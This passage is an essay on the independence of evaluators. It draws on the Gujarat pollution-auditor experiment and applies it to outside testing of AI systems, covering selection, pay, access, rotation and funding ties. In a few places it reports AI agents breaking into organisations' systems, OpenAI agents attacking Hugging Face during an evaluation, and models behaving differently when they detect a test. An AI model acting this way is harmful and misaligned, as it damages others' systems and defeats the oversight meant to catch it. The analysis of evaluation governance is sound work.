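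OpenAI published its model's proofs, so other mathematicians could check them. The proofs help to establish what the model could do, but not how many points the official graders would have deducted for a poorly explained step. The claim about the model's ability is therefore much safer than the claim about the medal. A model that missed gold by one point would have been almost as impressive, but only the organisers could decide whether its solutions met their standard. A company that wants to claim a medal should agree with the organisers before the contest on who will grade the solutions and by which guidelines.

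## Who appoints and pays the evaluator

OpenAI chose the three former medallists who graded its Olympiad solutions. They may have graded fairly, but anyone who can choose their own evaluator can avoid a strict one. The power to change the evaluator is the easiest to overlook of the four powers over a worker's output. It includes appointing, paying and dismissing the people who judge.

The power to choose the evaluator can bias results even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose each of several testing firms has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault in a product. A company that hires one at random gets a clean report on a faulty product 20% of the time. If it hires three and shows its customers only the best report, the chance rises to 49%, assuming the firms' mistakes are independent. Testing firms also have a reason to be lenient, because they notice who gets hired again.

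### A field experiment on pollution auditors

The strongest causal evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution control board.

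Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system for two years. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, of which a random 233 came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit, about $900. Plants under the old rules reported paying 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
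- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

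| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of legal readings in the audits, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average underreporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the limit for soot and dust, while 59% were above it in the repeat measurements. Many auditors had apparently made up figures that were low enough to be legal but not so low that they looked suspicious. The new rules removed most of the false reporting.

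Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit at a plant under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from better firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction, because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, since those plants also had poor records.

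The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the pollution cuts, and the board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It had used those penalties in the year before the experiment, when it disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. Accurate reports therefore probably changed plants' behavior because the board was likely to act on them.

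J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the board made random assignment part of its rules in 2015. J-PAL is Duflo and her colleagues' research network, so it has an interest in reporting this, but 3ie, which supported the study, also reports that the board's revised scheme cited the findings.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool, the repeat measurements and the bonus for accuracy, because all four applied to every plant under the new rules. The sample was too small to test each one on its own.

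The parts probably depend on one another. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, auditors can win work by being lenient. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. An auditor who receives a generous fee but faces no checks can take a bribe as well.

Of the individual parts of the new rules, the bonus has the best evidence about its effect. Reported pollution at plants under these rules had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The bonus started for everyone at the same time, so this comparison isn't randomised, and something else that changed at the start of the second year could explain the jump.

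The bonus probably wasn't enough by itself, though. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than skipping it, but the highest fee was only 17,500 rupees more than the lowest. An auditor who cared only about that year's income could still have gained by inventing the readings. Those who measured honestly may have feared losing future work or their licence. Reports had also already improved in the first year, when accuracy didn't affect the fee.

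### How far a factory resembles an AI company

The closest parallel to an industrial plant that pays its own auditor is a company that pays an outside firm to test its AI system. The problem also arises in a small project that uses a judge model. The model's supplier has an interest in being hired again, even though the model itself does not. A team that tries five judges and keeps the one that gives its agent the highest scores is acting like a plant that looks for a lenient auditor.

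The remedy is harder to transfer to AI outputs. The amount of soot in a chimney is a physical quantity, so a second measurement with the same instruments gives a fairly reliable answer. A second review of a patch or a diagnosis gives another opinion, and even Penda's physicians often disagreed about the same patient visit. If evaluators earned more for matching a second reviewer, they would have a reason to guess the reviewer's likely answer, even when they disagreed with it. A bonus for accuracy makes more sense when the right answer is known, as with a planted fault.

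Random assignment can make evaluators more willing to report faults, but it doesn't make faults easier to find. Gujarat's auditors could have found out how much the plants polluted, though many chose not to, whereas evaluators of AI often can't find out what they need to know. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to ensure that test results hold outside the settings tested.

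Plant operators knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters that day and switch them off afterwards. AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test. Unannounced visits help with factories, but a model may still detect an unannounced test from its content.

Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms worked at the plants in the experiment, and more wanted to join the new scheme than there was work for. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI systems, and they aren't interchangeable, since a group that tests knowledge of dangerous viruses may know little about hacking. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, as its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

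Finally, plants risked closure if they failed to submit an audit, though about 30% still submitted none in a given year. AI companies face no comparable penalty for refusing an outside evaluation. The experiment is good evidence that letting a company choose and pay its evaluator can distort the verdict, but it doesn't show how large the distortion is at AI companies or how much the same reform would help.

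### Replacing an auditor

Changing auditors regularly is another way to loosen their ties to a client, though it achieves little if the client can replace one lenient auditor with another. Before the experiment, Gujarat already barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board also recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. These rules applied to all the plants, so the experiment doesn't measure their effect, but the heavy misreporting happened despite them.

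After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the United States considered making companies change auditors regularly. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from consulting for the company. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act restricted the other services that auditors can sell to their clients and created a body to oversee auditors. It also requires the partner who leads an audit to step aside after five years, but the firm can stay.

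The argument against rotation is that a new auditor knows less. A fault reaches the report only if the auditor both finds it and is willing to report it, so

share of faults reported = share found × share of those reported

In an invented example, an auditor in the first year finds 50% of the faults and reports 95% of those, so 48% reach the report. By the fifth year the auditor finds 80% and reports 90% of those, so 72% reach the report. By the fifteenth year the auditor still finds 80% but has become close to the client and reports only 55% of those, so the figure falls to 44%. Annual rotation would keep it at 48%, which is almost as bad as no rotation. Replacing the lead partner but keeping the firm is a compromise, because the new partner inherits the files and the team's experience.

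An outside evaluator of an AI company faces the same trade-off. Learning how a company trains and monitors its models takes time, but an evaluator who spends years in its offices will also make friends there. A company could let the old and new evaluators work side by side for a while, the way a team runs two judge models in parallel. An outgoing evaluator who expects a successor to read the files also has more reason to be careful.

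Rotating evaluators doesn't change who pays them. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies' debt. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### Pledges, laws and a letter

During the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' systems, and AI companies came under pressure to let outsiders examine their work. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to have independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made a similar pledge. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that the pledges left open who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see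 and whom they would report to.

Anthropic announced the first such partnership in mid-September, with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic selected the evaluator and provides the access. NPR reports that Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies, and that neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release. As with Arthur Andersen, a harsh report could endanger the firm's other income. Accenture won't necessarily be lenient, but a firm with no other business at stake would be easier to trust.

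On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, among other steps. The accord is voluntary, so each company can choose an evaluator that suits it, and an evaluator that loses access has no obvious way to get it back.

California has gone further towards deciding who counts as an evaluator. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", the bodies that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a register of evaluators. Newsom also appointed a group of experts, due to report in November, to recommend whether the state should require companies to embed evaluators and define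 an adequate audit. Companies still sign contracts with the evaluators who judge their products. A register could make random assignment possible by identifying qualified evaluators to draw from, but it doesn't by itself stop companies from choosing their own.

More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a non-binding open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. They want evaluators to have full editorial control over their reports and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They also want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. Companies would still select the evaluators, but a company with several would find it harder to silence criticism by dismissing one.

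| Power | Gujarat's old rules | Gujarat's experiment | AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the evaluator | The plant | Researchers, at random | Usually the company |
| Pay the evaluator | The plant | A central pool | The company for some, donors for others |
| Grant access | The plant, under a legal duty | The plant, under a legal duty | The company, by agreement |
| Report the results | The auditor, to the plant and the board | The same | The company, the evaluator or both |
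| Dismiss the evaluator | The plant | Not the plant | Usually the company, by ending the contract or access |

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pool the money for evaluators, so that no company pays its own evaluator directly. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The pool would copy one part of the Gujarat reform. But if each company still chose its own evaluator, evaluators would have to please companies to get a share of the pool.

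People disagree about whether the law should require evaluations. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both laws, thinks strong requirements can stop companies from testing their models just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are only trying to comply. The group's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites as an example a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Gujarat audits support parts of both arguments, because they were compulsory but mostly worthless until someone checked the auditors.

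### Access as a form of payment

An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still depend on it. METR says it doesn't take payment from AI companies, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing power. It has disclosed that this and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Jefferson Public Radio reports that evaluators have told Bauer-Kahan they are careful around companies to avoid losing access.

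Companies can also limit what an evaluator finds by limiting its time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models on biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. It narrowed its work to fit that time, but then got only four days. AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio used for this disclosure, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside groups often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

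Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators face similar limits more generally, often getting little time, little information and restricted access to the models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so a company could follow the code's wording while giving evaluators much less than they think they need. Charnock and colleagues propose a standard way to describe levels of access, which would at least let readers see how much access an evaluator had.

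Even generous access just before release may come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argued in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release is no longer the main barrier to harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which supports his argument. Embedded evaluators could examine models much earlier, but they need the company's permission to be there every day, which gives the company more ways to pressure them.

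### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator relies on company employees who know where to look, and the company controls their jobs too. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine internal records and gave them access to its offices for six days. Tomek Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

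OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers because an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company added that the breach went beyond what the three had described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

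The researchers dispute this. In posts that appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that other employees would be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

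Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI hasn't published evidence of the breach, and it says it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers can describe only what the company told them. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid.

If employees don't know exactly what they may tell METR, the cautious choice is to tell it less. A written agreement between the company and the evaluator could list what employees may share and name someone outside their chain of command to settle doubtful cases. This would protect honest employees and make real breaches easier to prove.

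### Who funds the evaluators

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much research on AI risk.

Bak-Coleman (2026) makes this criticism most fully in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who leads the evaluator Guidelight and previously worked for OpenAI and for an effective altruism charity. Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He asks how people would feel if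 oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected those companies.

He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable funds and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than any individual's intentions, and that the public has to be able to believe an evaluator is independent.

Robin Bloomfield, co-founder of a British system safety consultancy, gave NPR a more practical defence of such ties. He said that people with enough expertise to evaluate these systems will probably have had some contact with the companies. METR discloses that it shares a building with some AI company staff and that some people on its projects have close personal relationships with such staff. Its policy is to weigh the skills it needs against possible bias. Disclosure lets readers judge the risk, but it doesn't remove any bias.

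Bak-Coleman shows that connections exist but doesn't try to show that they changed any verdict. It isn't obvious which way they would bias one. An investor in an AI company gains from a favourable report, whereas a charity that worries about extinction may prefer an alarming one. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack embarrassed OpenAI, so METR's ties don't stop it from publishing criticism, although outsiders can't see what an evaluator chose to leave out.

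In Gujarat, the researchers measured how biased the auditors were by sending someone else to take readings at the same chimneys. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to give several evaluators with different funders the same access to the same system, and have each write its report before seeing the others'. If evaluators with the same kind of funding consistently reached milder or harsher verdicts than the rest, that would be much better evidence of bias than a chart of who has worked with whom.
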